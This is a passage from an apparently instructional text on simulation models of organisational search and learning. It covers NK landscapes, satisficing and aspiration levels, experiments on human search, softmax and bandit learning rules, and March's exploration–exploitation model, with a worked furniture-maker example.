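The furniture example shows why. Suppose customers stop trusting made-to-measure furniture that they can't see in a shop, and the contribution of channel 1 with product 1 falls from 0.9 to 0.1. The performance of combination 111 drops from 0.8 to 0.533, and the best combination is now 000, at 0.6. But 111 is still a peak, because its three neighbours perform at 0.4, 0.367 and 0.267. Firms there have lost a third of their performance, and no single change helps. To reach 000, they must change all three choices at once, and a random jump has a one in seven chance of landing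 on it. If K were 0, the fall in one contribution would require at most one change.

### More options and worse judgement

Letting simulated firms weigh several options at once does not always help them. If the furniture maker compares all three one-choice changes each time and takes the best, it reaches 111 from only half of the starting points, and its average falls from 0.733 to 0.700. From 010 and from 100, the largest immediate gain leads to 000, so this firm always moves there. A firm that considers one change at a time sometimes moves to 110 instead, and then to 111. On a different landscape, comparing all the changes could work better.

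Searching further away is more reliable. A firm that compares every option within two changes and takes the best reaches 111 from seven of the eight starts and averages 0.775. It stays stuck if it starts at 000, because the two peaks are three changes apart. Chang and Harrington note that a firm able to change everything at once will eventually find the best combination on any landscape, but that this may take a very long time when N is large. Searching further also requires many more comparisons, since a firm with 10 choices has 10 options within one change and 55 within two.

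In most NK models, a firm can always tell whether an option is better. *Two Faces of Search* (Knudsen and Levinthal, 2007) treats generating alternatives and evaluating them as separate activities, either of which can be imperfect. For example, the furniture maker might look at one neighbouring option per period and misjudge it with some fixed probability, so it sometimes adopts a worse option or rejects a better one.

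| Probability of misjudging an option | Long-run average performance |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.733 |
| 1% | 0.761 |
| 10% | 0.674 |

Rare mistakes help because they move firms off the lower peak more easily than off the higher one. A firm that leaves 000 by mistake has a 19 in 36 chance of going on to 111. A firm that leaves 111 by mistake usually climbs straight back, and only a wrong step to 101 gives it a chance, one in four, of ending at 000. Frequent mistakes hurt because firms spend too much time away from either peak. Even rare mistakes take a long time to help. With a 1% error rate, a firm at 000 needs about 190 periods on average to reach 111, which is about 16 years if a period is a month.

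The error here is in evaluating a proposed change. A firm may also get noisy results from an option it has already adopted and have to try it repeatedly, but that is more a problem of learning than of search.

### Coarse mental maps

Models of local search assume that a firm knows nothing about the landscape beyond its immediate neighbourhood, but managers usually have a rough theory of their business. In *Looking forward and looking backward*, Gavetti and Levinthal (2000) gave their agents such a theory as a map with fewer dimensions than the real landscape. The agents used the map to look forward and choose a region, and they used experience to find improvements within it. Although the maps were crude, they were a powerful guide to early search.

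Suppose the furniture maker's map contains only the sales channel, and its managers know how well shops and online sales do on average over all settings of the other two choices. The averages are 0.425 for shops and 0.525 for online sales, so the firm goes online and sets the other two choices at random. Local search from there reaches 111 with a probability of 81%, and average performance rises from 0.733 to 0.763. If the managers also keep the channel fixed while they search the other two choices, they reach 111 every time, because they can't take the step back towards shops that sometimes leads to the lower peak.

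A different map, containing only the production choice, leaves the firm worse off than having no map. Its averages are 0.483 for producing for stock and 0.467 for producing on demand, so the firm chooses stock, reaches 111 only half the time and averages 0.700. The map's averages are accurate, but the production choice alone is a poor guide to the best combination. A modeller who adds a mental map therefore has to decide what it leaves out and whether firms may act against it, and should try several maps before concluding that thinking ahead helps.

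### Dividing the choices among departments

In Levinthal's model a single agent stands for the whole firm. When departments control different choices, one department's improvement can undo another's.

If each of the furniture maker's three choices has its own manager, who cares only about that choice's contribution, the firm can end up in an endless cycle. Suppose the firm starts at 010. The sales manager moves online because this would raise the sales choice's contribution from 0.3 to 0.9. At the same time, the product manager goes back to standard sizes because this would raise the product choice's contribution from 0.4 to 0.7. The firm is now at 100, where the sales manager wants shops again and the production manager wants to produce on demand. These changes take the firm to 001, and the next round returns it to 010. The firm repeats this cycle forever, with a performance of 0.4, 0.4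 and 0.3. Six of the eight starting points lead to cycles of this kind. The average performance over all starting points is 0.475, the same as the firm would get by choosing at random.

The results depend heavily on when the managers decide. If they decide in turn, with production first, then product, then sales, every firm settles within one round and the average is 0.7. In the reverse order, half of the starting points still lead to endless cycles. If the computer shuffles the order each round, as Axtell recommends for simulations in general, every firm settles eventually and the average is again 0.7.

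A chief executive who blocked every change that lowered the firm's total performance would also end the circuits, but the firm would again be stuck if it reached 000. Rivkin and Siggelkow studied this trade-off between search and stability in 2003, in a model that Chang and Harrington describe in detail. A firm has two managers, who each control three choices. In every period, each manager compares the current settings with a fixed number of alternatives and ranks them by a weighted average of the two departments' performance. The more a manager cares about the firm as a whole, the higher the weight on the other department. Each manager sends the best few proposals to the chief executive, who either approves them automatically or picks the combination that is best for the firm.

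An active chief executive did not help when K was 0, because there was nothing to coordinate and approval slowed the firm down. At moderate K an active chief executive improved performance. At high K the firm did better when the managers had the authority, because an active chief executive kept moving it to the nearest improvement and it soon got stuck on one of the many poor peaks. Having the managers send up more proposals helped, but enabling the chief executive to compare more combinations did not solve the problem. In complex environments without central control, more capable managers could harm the firm, because they considered options far from the current ones and so kept changing the conditions under which their colleagues were trying to improve.

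Siggelkow and Levinthal, also in 2003, compared firms that stayed centralised, firms that stayed decentralised and firms that began with separate departments and later reunited them, typically after 25 periods. They averaged the results over 10,000 landscapes with N = 6. Where choices interacted across departments, the reunited firms eventually did best. Their early disorder kept them from settling too soon, and the later coordination let them climb the better peak they had found.

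Units may also search the same landscape in parallel, like the branches of a chain. Ken Kollman and colleagues simulated this in 2000 and compared two ways of spreading the units' findings. Headquarters could order every unit to adopt the best policy outright, or move the units towards it one attribute at a time. According to Chang and Harrington, the gradual method always did better, because units could keep what worked for them while trying what had worked elsewhere. Its advantage was largest at moderate K, because on easy landscapes nearly every unit finds the best combination alone, and on very rugged ones pieces of one good solution rarely fit into another.

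### Modelling choices that drive the results

How a firm should divide its work depends on the pattern of interactions as well as on K. With K = 2 and six choices, the interactions may lie entirely within two blocks of three, or they may run across the whole firm. If each of two departments handles one block, neither affects the other and a chief executive has nothing to coordinate. Siggelkow and Levinthal found that decentralised firms then improved faster than centralised ones. This was because the simulation let each department test one idea per period, so the decentralised firm tested two and the centralised firm one. A modeller who compares structures should either give them equal numbers of tests or justify the difference.

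Even when choices divide perfectly into blocks, giving each manager one block isn't always best. Rivkin and Siggelkow got better results by giving one manager choices 1, 2 and 6 and the other choices 3, 4 and 5, provided that an active and well-informed chief executive coordinated them. Under this split, each manager's changes altered the other's landscape, which pushed the firm out of poor positions.

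The scale used to measure performance can also change a conclusion. On landscapes with N = 10 and K = 0, the best combination performs at 0.667 on average, because each contribution is the larger of two random numbers. At K = 9, the best of the 1,024 combinations averages about 0.79. A firm at 0.65 has therefore reached 98% of the best possible performance at K = 0 but about 82% at K = 9. Raw performance does not separate how hard a landscape is to search from how high its best performance is. *From Individual to Social Imitation* (2026) rescales performance so that 0 is the estimated lowest point of each landscape and 1 the estimated highest. In the furniture example, the average of 0.733 becomes 0.867 on that scale, while as a share of the best combination it is 0.917. All three measures are valid, but a table should use only one and state which.

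Which form of organisation performs better can depend on the time horizon. In Chang and Harrington's model of a retail chain, centralisation did well at first because similar stores could learn from one another, but decentralisation typically did better in the long run, when each store had adapted to its own customers. When customers' tastes kept shifting, the stores never got near their peaks, and centralisation kept its early advantage. Levinthal and Posen (2007), in *Myopia of Selection*, found that search strategies with the same long-run performance can differ in how many of their users survive. Competition may remove a slow searcher before its strategy produces good results. The final period of a run includes only the survivors, which is another reason to look at the whole run.

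Timing also affects models of imitation. *From Individual to Social Imitation* follows 100 firms for 200 rounds, and a firm imitates others only when no local change helps. The model therefore compares forms of imitation among firms that are already on local peaks, and their ranking might differ if firms copied others before searching for themselves. *Improving Today, Narrowing Tomorrow* (2026) also has stuck firms learn from others, but it adds a second stage of 200 rounds to study what happens after a disruption. A practice that raises performance in the first stage may leave an industry with less variety to draw on in the second.

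### Objections to NK models

Critics object that Kauffman's model describes organisms and fits firms badly. In the standard version, the landscape is fixed and the same for every firm, a single number measures success, and firms do not affect one another's results. Search is often free, and a better result many years away counts as much as one tomorrow. The model also represents a firm as a string of yes-or-no choices, which leaves out the people and internal conflicts that real managers have to deal with.

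Competition is the most serious of these omissions because it can reverse the meaning of a result. Suppose that the performance of each combination falls by 0.6 times the share of firms that use it. Two thirds of the furniture makers are at 111, where performance is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. The remaining third are at 000, where it is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. Firms stuck on the "inferior" peak now do as well as the others. Bisilkas's *Adaptation on Rugged Landscapes*, which takes its title from Levinthal, separates the value of an organisational form from what an organisation earns with it once rivals compete for the same market.

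Researchers have dealt with other omissions in the same way. Levinthal already let the environment change, and Siggelkow and Rivkin, in *Speed and search*, control both the turbulence and the complexity that firms with several departments face. *Search Heuristics Under Multiple Objectives* (2026) gives firms more than one goal and stresses that performance depends on the search rule and the landscape together. *The Value of Moderate Obsession* replaces the NK landscape with one based on fractal geometry, on which firms may have a preferred direction of search. Chang and Harrington derive their retail landscape from customers' preferences. A store's profit falls as its practices move further from those its customers want, and the number of peaks grows with customers' sensitivity to that distance, so the modeller doesn't have to choose K.

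Critics argue that if additions such as rivals or search costs matter enough to publish, the basic model must be inadequate, yet most new studies still start from it. This is a fair complaint about any study whose conclusion would change if rivals or search costs were included. The basic model is still useful as a point of comparison, because a modeller who starts from the standard landscape and adds rivals can see what difference the rivals make.

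A second group of objections concerns evidence. Simulators average results over thousands of landscapes, but critics point out that no real firm is an average firm. In the furniture example, the average performance is 0.733, but every firm ends with 0.6 or 0.8. Reporting the full distribution of results answers that objection. A harder objection is that nobody can usually tell which landscape a given manager faces. Rivkin and Siggelkow's advice on centralisation differs for low, moderate and high K, so a manager who can't estimate K doesn't know which part to follow. Deriving the landscape from customers' preferences helps only if somebody can measure those preferences. Until someone can identify a firm's landscape, NK results support conditional statements such as "if choices interact strongly, then central approval tends to stop search too early", but not forecasts for a particular company.

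The critics also give examples of misuse. They say that Welter and Kim's 2018 simulation of effectuation, a theory of how entrepreneurs decide, left out central parts of the theory, such as the idea that entrepreneurs risk only what they can afford to lose. A result from such a simulation does not test the theory. In 2007 Lenox, Rockart and Lewin fed costs from an NK model into a standard model of competition between firms. The critics think the outcome followed from the known behaviour of the two models, so no simulation was necessary.

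Any simulation can be misused in this way, but the misuse is easy to overlook in an NK model because few reviewers have built one. Researchers can guard against it by listing the parts of the theory and showing where each appears in the code, by reproducing a published result before adding anything new (as *From Individual to Social Imitation* does with an earlier model of imitation), and by releasing the code. The CoMSES catalogue of agent-based models lists no code for *Speed and search*, so anyone building on it has to work from the description.

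Puranam and colleagues count local hill climbing, in which people search one change at a time, among the four main behavioural assumptions in models of organisations. They argue for checking in the laboratory whether people actually search this way, by giving them an NK problem and watching what they try.

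## Aspiration levels: when search starts and when it stops

The furniture makers in the last section search in every period and stop only when no option within reach is better. Simon's house seller instead takes the first offer that reaches an acceptable price. Anyone who programs such an agent has to decide what starts a search, what ends it, and how the aspiration level changes with experience.

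### A satisficing rule and two ways it fails

A simple version of the rule has four steps, which the firm repeats in every period.

1. The firm compares its performance P with its aspiration level A. If P is at least A, it doesn't search.
2. If P is below A, the firm examines other options one at a time, usually starting with those closest to what it does now.
3. It adopts the first option that reaches A. If it has examined a set number without success, it gives up for this period and keeps what it has.
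4. It moves its aspiration level towards its latest result: new A = (1 − α) × A + α × P.

The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how fast the aspiration level adjusts. Simon suggested that aspirations rise when good options are easy to find and fall when they are hard to find. Step 4 is a common way to program this. The arithmetic is the same as when the purchasing manager revised her belief about a supplier.

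Suppose two furniture makers follow this rule with α = 0.5. A modest firm sells made-to-measure furniture online but produces for stock (combination 110, performance 0.533), and starts with an aspiration of 0.5. An ambitious firm already has the best combination (111, performance 0.8) but starts with an aspiration of 0.9.

| Period | Modest firm's aspiration (performance 0.533) | Ambitious firm's aspiration (performance 0.8) |
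|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.900 |
| 2 | 0.517 | 0.850 |
| 3 | 0.525 | 0.825 |
| 4 | 0.529 | 0.813 |
| 5 | 0.531 | 0.806 |

The modest firm never searches, although producing on demand would raise its performance to 0.8. Its aspiration rises towards 0.533 but never passes it. The ambitious firm searches in every period because its aspiration falls towards 0.8 without reaching it. If each option costs 0.01 to examine and the firm examines its three neighbours, it earns 0.77 instead of 0.8 for as long as it keeps searching. With a tolerance that ignores shortfalls of less than 0.01, the firm stops searching in period 5.

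When results are noisy, the search rule also needs a tolerance for small shortfalls. A firm whose aspiration has settled at its own average result will fall below it about half the time by chance, so without a tolerance it will keep searching whether or not a better option exists.

Many models also let firms compare themselves with competitors. Richard Cyert and James March proposed in 1963 that a firm's aspiration depends on its own past and on its peers' results. Suppose each furniture maker gives equal weight to its own aspiration from period 1 and to the other's performance. The modest firm now aims for 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.65, so it searches and finds 111. The ambitious firm aims for 0.717 and stops searching. But a firm at the lower peak, 000, whose performance and aspiration are both 0.6, would aim for 0.7 after seeing a competitor at 0.8. It would search without finding an improvement,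 because none of its neighbours performs better than 0.4.

### Managers who satisfice

*Modeling Managerial Search Behavior based on Simon's Concept of Satisficing* (Wall, 2021) puts satisficing managers and hill climbers into the same NK organisation. The firm makes 12 yes-or-no choices, and each of four managers controls three of them. A manager's pay depends on the performance of her own three choices. She assumes her colleagues will change nothing, and misjudges each new option by a random error with a standard deviation of 0.05.

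Managers in Wall's model have an aspiration for the improvement in performance rather than its level. A manager adopts the first option that she expects to improve performance by at least a, where a starts at 0. After each period, a becomes half its old value plus half the change in performance she experienced. If a misjudged option and her colleagues' moves together lower her department's performance by 0.1, a falls from 0 to −0.05, and she will next accept an option that she expects to lower performance by up to 0.05. She is initially willing to examine two options. This limit grows by one after every search that reaches it without success, and shrinks when she finds an acceptable option quickly.

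The hill climbers compare all their options and choose the best, but only if it improves on their current choices. One type looks at two options per period, each one change away from its current choices. The other looks at six of the seven alternatives to its current set of three choices. Wall simulated each case 2,500 times for 250 periods. The next table gives performance as a share of the best possible.

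| | Final performance | Runs that ended at the best combination | Periods in which the firm changed something |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Departments independent** | | | |
| Satisficing | 0.993 | 60.0% | 22.4% |
| Hill climbing, two options | 0.951 | 15.3% | 12.3% |
| Hill climbing, six options | 0.996 | 66.6% | 20.6% |
| **Departments moderately interdependent** | | | |
| Satisficing | 0.855 | 9.8% | 59.8% |
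| Hill climbing, two options | 0.890 | 6.8% | 10.9% |
| Hill climbing, six options | 0.752 | 4.9% | 83.5% |

When the departments are independent, satisficing does almost as well as the broadest hill climbing. When they affect one another, the narrowest search gives the best average performance, although satisficers find the best combination most often. As in Rivkin and Siggelkow's model, managers who examine more options keep changing the conditions for their colleagues, and the firm never settles. At the highest interdependence Wall tested, satisficing firms changed something in about 83% of periods.

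The managers in Wall's model search in every period, because the model has no equivalent of step 1 in the rule above. In independent departments, managers who have found the best combination keep failing to improve on it, so they widen their search to nearly six options and keep it that wide, much like the ambitious furniture maker.

The satisficers also differ from the two-option hill climbers in how many options they may examine, how far away those options lie and which ones they accept, so the results don't show how much of the gap comes from satisficing itself. The six-option hill climbers, who never knowingly accept a decline, did even worse in interdependent firms, which suggests that the breadth of search matters most. A run with satisficers limited to two neighbouring options would test this.

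### How people search in an NK task

*Search on Rugged Landscapes* (Billinger, Stieglitz and Schumacher, 2014) reports an experiment that recorded what people tried when given an NK problem, presented as designing art for aliens. Janjic (2019) describes the set-up in *Studying Search in Structures*. Each participant combined ten symbols, which allowed 1,024 possible artworks, and learned the payoff of each attempt before making the next. With 25 rounds, nobody could try more than 2.4% of the possibilities. The customers were aliens so that participants couldn't rely on what they knew about human taste. The experimenters also varied K.

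Participants stayed close to an artwork that had succeeded, and gradually changed more symbols at a time after failures. K had no direct effect on this behaviour, but it changed how often people succeeded or failed, and so how widely they searched. Based on this result, a modeller can use one search rule for all values of K, and the landscape will produce the differences in how widely agents search.

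Participants also gave up on local improvements too early. Suppose two of the ten artworks one change away are better than the current one. Someone who tries three of the ten at random and then moves on will miss both 47% of the time, and someone who tries five will miss both 22% of the time. The harm depends on the landscape. When K is at its maximum, an artwork's value doesn't help predict its neighbours' values, so leaving early does no harm. When K is low, leaving early gives up the advantage of searching near a good artwork.

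The usual assumption of pure local search therefore misrepresents how people search in two ways. Its agents try every neighbour and then stay on the local peak forever, and people do neither. A furniture maker at 000 that tried all the single changes, then all the double ones and finally the triple one would reach 111 by its seventh attempt, while a pure local searcher would stay at 000. Models of pure local search may therefore exaggerate how long a firm's starting point determines its form. That lasting influence was one of Levinthal's main results.

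But participants in the game could change all ten symbols as easily as one, while a firm pays heavily to overhaul its products, factories and sales channels at once. So local search may still describe firms fairly well, even if it describes how people think poorly. A modeller who uses it should justify it by the cost of change and check whether the results hold when agents search more widely after failure.

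### Later experiments

Billinger, Srikanth and colleagues (2021), in *Exploration and exploitation in complex search tasks*, found that people respond to different feedback when deciding whether to keep searching than when deciding how much to change. Good early results raised participants' idea of what was achievable and kept them experimenting for longer. Recent results influenced how radical their changes were, especially late in the task.

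The update in step 4 does not easily reproduce the lasting effect of early results. After 20 updates, the starting aspiration has a weight of about one millionth with α = 0.5, and 12% with α = 0.1. A modeller who wants early experience to matter needs a small α or a separate memory of the first results. The decision about search distance can respond to the latest result alone.

Supervision also changes how people search. *Managing exploration in organizations* (Richter, Janjic and colleagues, 2023) reports four experiments in which 444 participants played a version of the alien game for 40 rounds. They were paid for their total over all rounds, so each poor attempt lowered their pay. In the 2014 experiment, participants had to find the single best artwork, so a poor attempt only used up a round.

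In the main experiment, a simulated boss interrupted some participants every five rounds. The boss told them how often their recent payoffs had been above or below their earlier average, which they could already work out from the screen, and asked them to justify their choices. These participants changed an average of 1.56 symbols per round from their best artwork so far, compared with 1.20 for those without a boss. Feedback alone also increased search, but a request for reasons alone did not. Richter and colleagues think that people search longer and further to look industrious when their boss cannot judge how good their results are.

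Feedback from a simulated colleague or intern had no detectable effect, and Richter and colleagues conclude that feedback must come from a superior to have one. Their direct comparisons support this only weakly, because the boss's effect did not differ significantly from the colleague's (p = 0.051) or the intern's (p = 0.111) at the usual 0.05 level.

People in the 2014 experiment already left good neighbourhoods too early, so a boss who makes them search more widely could easily lower their results. Richter and colleagues say the benefit depends on the complexity of the problem and the cost of search. The finding means that modellers may need to give an employee in a simulated hierarchy a wider search rule than the same person working alone.

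Janjic describes a 2012 experiment by Winter Mason and Duncan Watts in which participants drilled for oil on a simulated map, and some could see what others had found. Earlier simulations had suggested that groups do better when information spreads slowly, because members do not all copy the same mediocre solution. In the experiment, groups did better when information spread quickly, because their members explored more.

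### Reference points taken from peers

*Signposts for Problemistic Search* (Zeijen, Romagnoli and Marengo, 2025) models firms that judge themselves entirely by their rank among their peers. "Problemistic search" is Cyert and March's term for search triggered by a problem, such as performance below aspiration. Each firm has an upper reference point, its aspiration level, and a lower one, its survival point, below which it refuses to fall. If these are 0.75 and 0.25, a firm is satisfied once it is in the top quarter and won't accept anything that would put it in the bottom quarter.

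All the firms follow the same procedure in every period.

1. A firm at or above its upper point does nothing.
2. A firm below it looks at every option one change away. If any would bring it up to the upper point, it picks one of those at random.
3. If none would, it picks at random among the options at or above its lower point, even if they are worse than what it has now.
4. If there are none of those either, it stays where it is.

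Firms can leave a local peak because they are willing to accept worse performance in step 3. Suppose 67 of 100 furniture makers are at 111, 30 are at 000, and 3 perform at 0.4. The upper point of 0.75 corresponds to a performance of 0.8. With a lower point of 0.25, a firm at 000 can't accept less than 0.6, so it is stuck. With a lower point of 0.01, its floor is 0.4, so it can go online or offer made-to-measure furniture and continue from there. As long as the floor stays at 0.4, the firm reaches 111 after 4.4 periods on average. If the 3 weakest firms improved before it left 000, the floor would rise to 0.6 and the firm would be stuck too.

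When all 100 firms in a simulation had the same reference points, the upper point mattered most at first, because it determined who searched, but the lower point mattered more in the long run. In populations with a very low lower point and any upper point above about 0.4, every firm ended at the best combination. Even firms with modest aims kept searching, because their competitors' progress raised the performance they needed to reach their target rank. Firms that aimed for the very top but tolerated no bad results did worst.

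Competition changed which firms did best. Zeijen and colleagues simulated a population of 90 firms of nine types and replaced five firms per period, with poor performers most likely to be replaced. Firms with an upper point of 0.75 and a lower point of 0.25 survived best. Firms that aimed for first place but would accept almost any performance on the way searched too long, and those with an upper point of 0.51 and a lower point of 0.5 had almost no room between the two. When only one firm was replaced per period, firms with a low upper point and a very low lower point dominated from around period 500, because slow searchers had time to succeed.

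Comparison with peers therefore helps when strong competitors show a firm that it could do better and weak ones keep its floor low. It does harm when competitors improve quickly and raise the floor before the firm has found a better solution. Firms with reference points of 0.75 and 0.25 did better among less successful types than among copies of themselves. Basing the reference points partly on the firm's own past performance improved results for every type of firm.

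Zeijen and colleagues illustrate the trap with Research In Motion, the maker of the BlackBerry phone. The company responded to the iPhone with a clickable screen and an app store, but refused to give up its keyboard because it expected performance to suffer too much. Their simulations suggest that tolerating more short-term losses would have helped only if the company had also stopped aiming to dominate the market. This reading is possible, but nobody can check it without knowing what the alternatives would have earned.

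The model depends heavily on firms choosing at random among acceptable options, even though they can see exactly how well each one performs. A manager would be unlikely to choose at random between options worth 0.79 and 0.41. When Zeijen and colleagues made firms tend to prefer the better option, results were better in the short run but worse in the long run. The long-run benefit of a low floor therefore depends partly on firms ignoring differences that few managers would ignore.

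### Evidence from company records

The organisation researcher Henrich Greve has tested these ideas on records of real firms. Zeijen and colleagues cite his 1998 study of risky organisational change for the view that firms become less likely to change once they reach their aspiration level but don't stop changing altogether. If so, step 1 of the satisficing rule is too strict. A modeller could instead start with a 30% chance of searching for firms below their aspiration level and a 10% chance for firms above it, then estimate both probabilities.

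In a 2006 study of factory expansion in shipbuilding, Greve and Pino Audia found that the risks firms took depended on whether they paid more attention to their aspiration level or their survival point. Firms pay more attention to whichever is closer to their current performance. A rule with only an aspiration level will therefore describe struggling firms badly.

The records do not establish how firms weigh their peers' performance against their own past performance, and studies of social comparison have produced mixed results. Zeijen and colleagues think one reason is that a firm can learn from a competitor's success both that it is doing badly and that something better exists, and researchers have often treated these two lessons as one. Researchers also usually measure peer performance by the industry average or median because they lack better data, although a firm may compare itself with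 only two or three rivals.

Records show what firms changed but seldom what they considered and rejected, so they reveal little about how firms search. They also do not show what a firm would have earned with a higher or lower aspiration level.

The weight a firm gives its peers in setting its aspiration is hard to work out, even for a single firm. Suppose a firm has earned a return of 10% in the past, its competitors average 6%, and this year it earns 8%. If it gives its own past a weight of w and its competitors the rest, its aspiration is 6 + 4w, which is above 8 only if w is greater than 0.5. If the firm then launches a new product, it could be disappointed because it cares mostly about its own past. It could equally care mostly about its competitors, be satisfied, and be a firm that would have launched the product anyway.

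## Learning rules: how simulated agents learn from results

Many agents know their options but lack a good estimate of what each is worth. For example, a manager who buys parts from supplier A or supplier B learns how reliable each one is only by ordering from it, and any order she uses to test one can't go to the other. Researchers call this a bandit problem, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. A gambler with a fixed budget faces several machines with unknown odds and has to find the best one by playing. Puranam and colleagues see the same structure in a company that divides capital among its divisions or chooses between research projects.

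### The two parts of a learning rule

A learning rule consists of a way to revise estimates and a way to choose. The usual revision is the one the manager made after the late delivery, written here as a formula:

new V = V + φ(r − V)

Here V is the estimated value of the option, r is the latest result and φ is the learning rate, between 0 and 1. Over many orders, the rule produces a weighted average of past results, in which the result from k orders ago has a weight of φ(1 − φ)ᵏ. The latest delivery has a weight of 10% when φ = 0.1 and 90% when φ = 0.9. Setting φ to 1/n at the nth order gives a plain average of all deliveries so far.

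The plain average is more accurate in a stable world but adapts slowly to change. Suppose supplier A's on-time rate drops from 0.75 to 0.25. On average, a manager with φ = 0.1 needs about seven more orders before her estimate falls below 0.5. A manager who takes the plain average of all her orders, and has already placed 1,000, needs about 1,000 more.

The usual choice rule is softmax, which gives each option a probability proportional to e^(V/τ). Under this rule, the manager with estimates of 0.5 for A and 0.66 for B picked B with probability 0.83 at τ = 0.1 and 0.54 at τ = 1. These probabilities depend only on the gap between the estimates divided by τ, so τ is measured in the same units as the payoffs. If a modeller values an on-time delivery at 100 instead of 1 and leaves τ at 0.1, the gap grows from 0.16 to 16 and the manager almost never tries A.

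### How learners get stuck

Suppose a manager orders once from each supplier and from then on always uses the one with the higher average. With probability 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125, A delivers late and B delivers on time. A's average is then 0, and B's can fall towards 0.5 but can't reach 0, so one manager in eight never orders again from A, the better supplier.

Another eighth of managers receive both first orders late. If they then choose at random until one supplier delivers on time, B, the less reliable supplier, does so first in 40% of cases, and they stay with it. This brings the share of managers who settle on B to at least 17.5%.

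Choice noise gets managers out of this trap, but it also makes them sometimes choose the worse option after they have learned which is better. The next table shows how often a manager who has written A off as worthless, and who knows B's true rate, tries A again. The last column shows how well she does once both her estimates are right.

| τ | She tries A again | On-time deliveries per 100 orders with correct estimates |
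|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Once in 22,000 orders | 74.8 |
| 0.1 | Once in 149 orders | 73.1 |
| 0.2 | Once in 13 orders | 69.4 |
| 1 | Once in 2.6 orders | 64.1 |

A modeller can avoid part of this loss by lowering τ as the agent gains experience. This also fits experiments in which people explored at first and switched less later. Alternatively, the modeller can raise τ when performance falls below the aspiration level. With an aspiration of 0.6, a manager who gets 0.5 from B would experiment and one who gets 0.75 from A would not. But if the first manager's aspiration adjusts to her own results, it soon falls to 0.5 and she stops experimenting.

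In 2001 Jerker Denrell and James March described a related bias, the hot stove effect, named after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and afterwards avoided cold ones too. If B is lucky at first, the manager orders from it again and discovers that she overrated it. If A is unlucky, she stops ordering from it and never discovers that she underrated it. Learners therefore tend to undervalue options with variable results, and so look averse to risk even when they are not programmed to dislike it. Suppose B's parts are worth exactly 0.5 every time, and the manager starts with a correct estimate of 0.75 for A. If φ is 0.5 or more, a single late delivery takes her estimate of A below 0.5, so on average she abandons the better supplier at the fourth order. With φ = 0.1, this takes at least four late deliveries.

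Fast learning also misleads managers who keep using both suppliers. In the original problem, where both suppliers are unreliable, a manager with φ = 0.1 would rank them wrongly about 5% of the time. With φ = 0.9 she would rank them wrongly 25% of the time, because her ranking depends mostly on the last few deliveries. Puranam and colleagues conclude that modellers should expect poor results at either extreme of φ or τ. They also report Hart Posen and Daniel Levinthal's 2012 finding that the best amount of exploration falls when payoffs change very often, because what an agent discovers goes out of date before the agent can use it.

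There is good evidence that individuals learn roughly this way. Puranam and colleagues cite many experiments in which reinforcement, the tendency to repeat what has worked, describes how people behave on unfamiliar tasks, and some in which softmax approximates their choices. People differ a lot in φ and τ, which is a reason to give simulated agents different values (a later section explains how to estimate them). The evidence for whole organisations is weaker because it consists largely of experience curves, which show performance improving quickly at first and then more slowly, and many other learning processes would produce the same curve.

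### March's model of an organisation that learns from its members

People in a firm also learn from its procedures, and the procedures change as the firm learns from its people. In *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, March (1991) modelled this exchange in isolation, so nobody in the model gets feedback from the outside world.

Reality consists of 30 dimensions, each set at random to 1 or −1. Each of 50 members holds a belief about every dimension, set to 1, −1 or 0 (no opinion) with equal probability. The organisation also has a code, which represents its rules, norms and procedures. The code starts with no opinion on any dimension. In each period, the members and the code learn from each other.

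1. Wherever the code has an opinion that differs from a member's belief, the member adopts the code's opinion with probability p₁, the socialisation rate.
2. The organisation identifies its superior group, the members whose beliefs match reality on more dimensions than the code does.
3. If the majority of this group disagrees with the code on a dimension, the code adopts the majority's view with probability 1 − (1 − p₂)ᵏ. Here p₂ is the code's learning rate, and k is the number in the group who differ from the code minus the number who agree with it. If six differ and two agree, k is 4, and the code changes with probability 0.34 when p₂ = 0.1 and 0.94 when p₂ = 0.5.
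4. In some versions, each member leaves with probability p₃ and a newcomer with random beliefs takes the place. Each dimension of reality may also flip with probability p₄.

Without turnover or outside change, the members and the code end up with identical beliefs, right or wrong. March ran each setting 80 times and measured how much of reality these final beliefs got right. They were more accurate when members learned slowly from the code, and most accurate when the code also adapted quickly.

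The organisational code can learn only from members who disagree with it. Suppose the code is wrong on one dimension and 17 members start with the right belief. If each member adopts the code's belief with probability p₁ = 0.1 per period, about 10 of them still hold the right belief after five periods, whereas with p₁ = 0.9 probably none do after two. A member who adopts the code quickly gains at once, since the code is usually more accurate than the average member, but everyone loses a possible correction to the code.

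March then mixed slow learners (p₁ = 0.1) with fast ones (p₁ = 0.9). A mixed group learned more than a uniform group with the same average learning rate. The slow learners contributed most of the improvement, but the fast learners got most of the benefit. Members therefore have no personal reason to learn slowly, so an organisation that lets them choose may end up with too few slow learners.

Turnover also preserves disagreement. When socialisation was fast, moderate turnover improved the code, although the newcomers knew less on average than the people they replaced. When socialisation was slow, turnover only did harm. Turnover became essential when reality changed. With p₄ = 0.02, a code that was 90% right and then stopped changing would be only 55% right after 50 periods, barely better than guessing. Without turnover, the code's knowledge rose and then decayed in this way. Replacing 10%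 of members per period kept it at a moderate level. The benefit would shrink if the firm hired people who thought like its existing members.

In *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited*, Rodan (2005) extended March's model and found that the best turnover in a stable environment was only about 1% per period, or one person in 50 every two periods. Once turnover passed about 3%, fast socialisation gave better results than slow. March's advice to socialise slowly therefore applies to organisations that few people join or leave.

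The model also assumes that the organisation can tell exactly who understands reality better than the code does, even though nobody observes reality. Rodan's organisation learned nothing when it chose its superior group by seniority alone. Chanda, Ray and McKelvey (2018) rebuilt the model for *The Continuum Conception of Exploration and Exploitation* and found that the members' learning rate made no difference if the code learned from everyone equally. Modellers who use March's result should therefore check how well the organisation they are modelling recognises the people who are right.

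### What happened when others rebuilt it

March's article describes the model in about two pages. Tivnan (2006), in *Preliminary Analysis of Distributional Equivalence in a Model Docking Study*, could not consistently reproduce March's patterns from the article and succeeded only with the notes of an earlier replication team. March then supplied the original program, and a software engineer ran it for comparison. Tivnan compared the two programs three times at each of 27 combinations of p₁ and p₂. Of the 81 tests, one found a significant difference, fewer than the four or so expected by chance. However, with 80 runs of each program, such a test detects only large differences, so the results are better evidence that the programs produce the same pattern than that they produce the same exact numbers.

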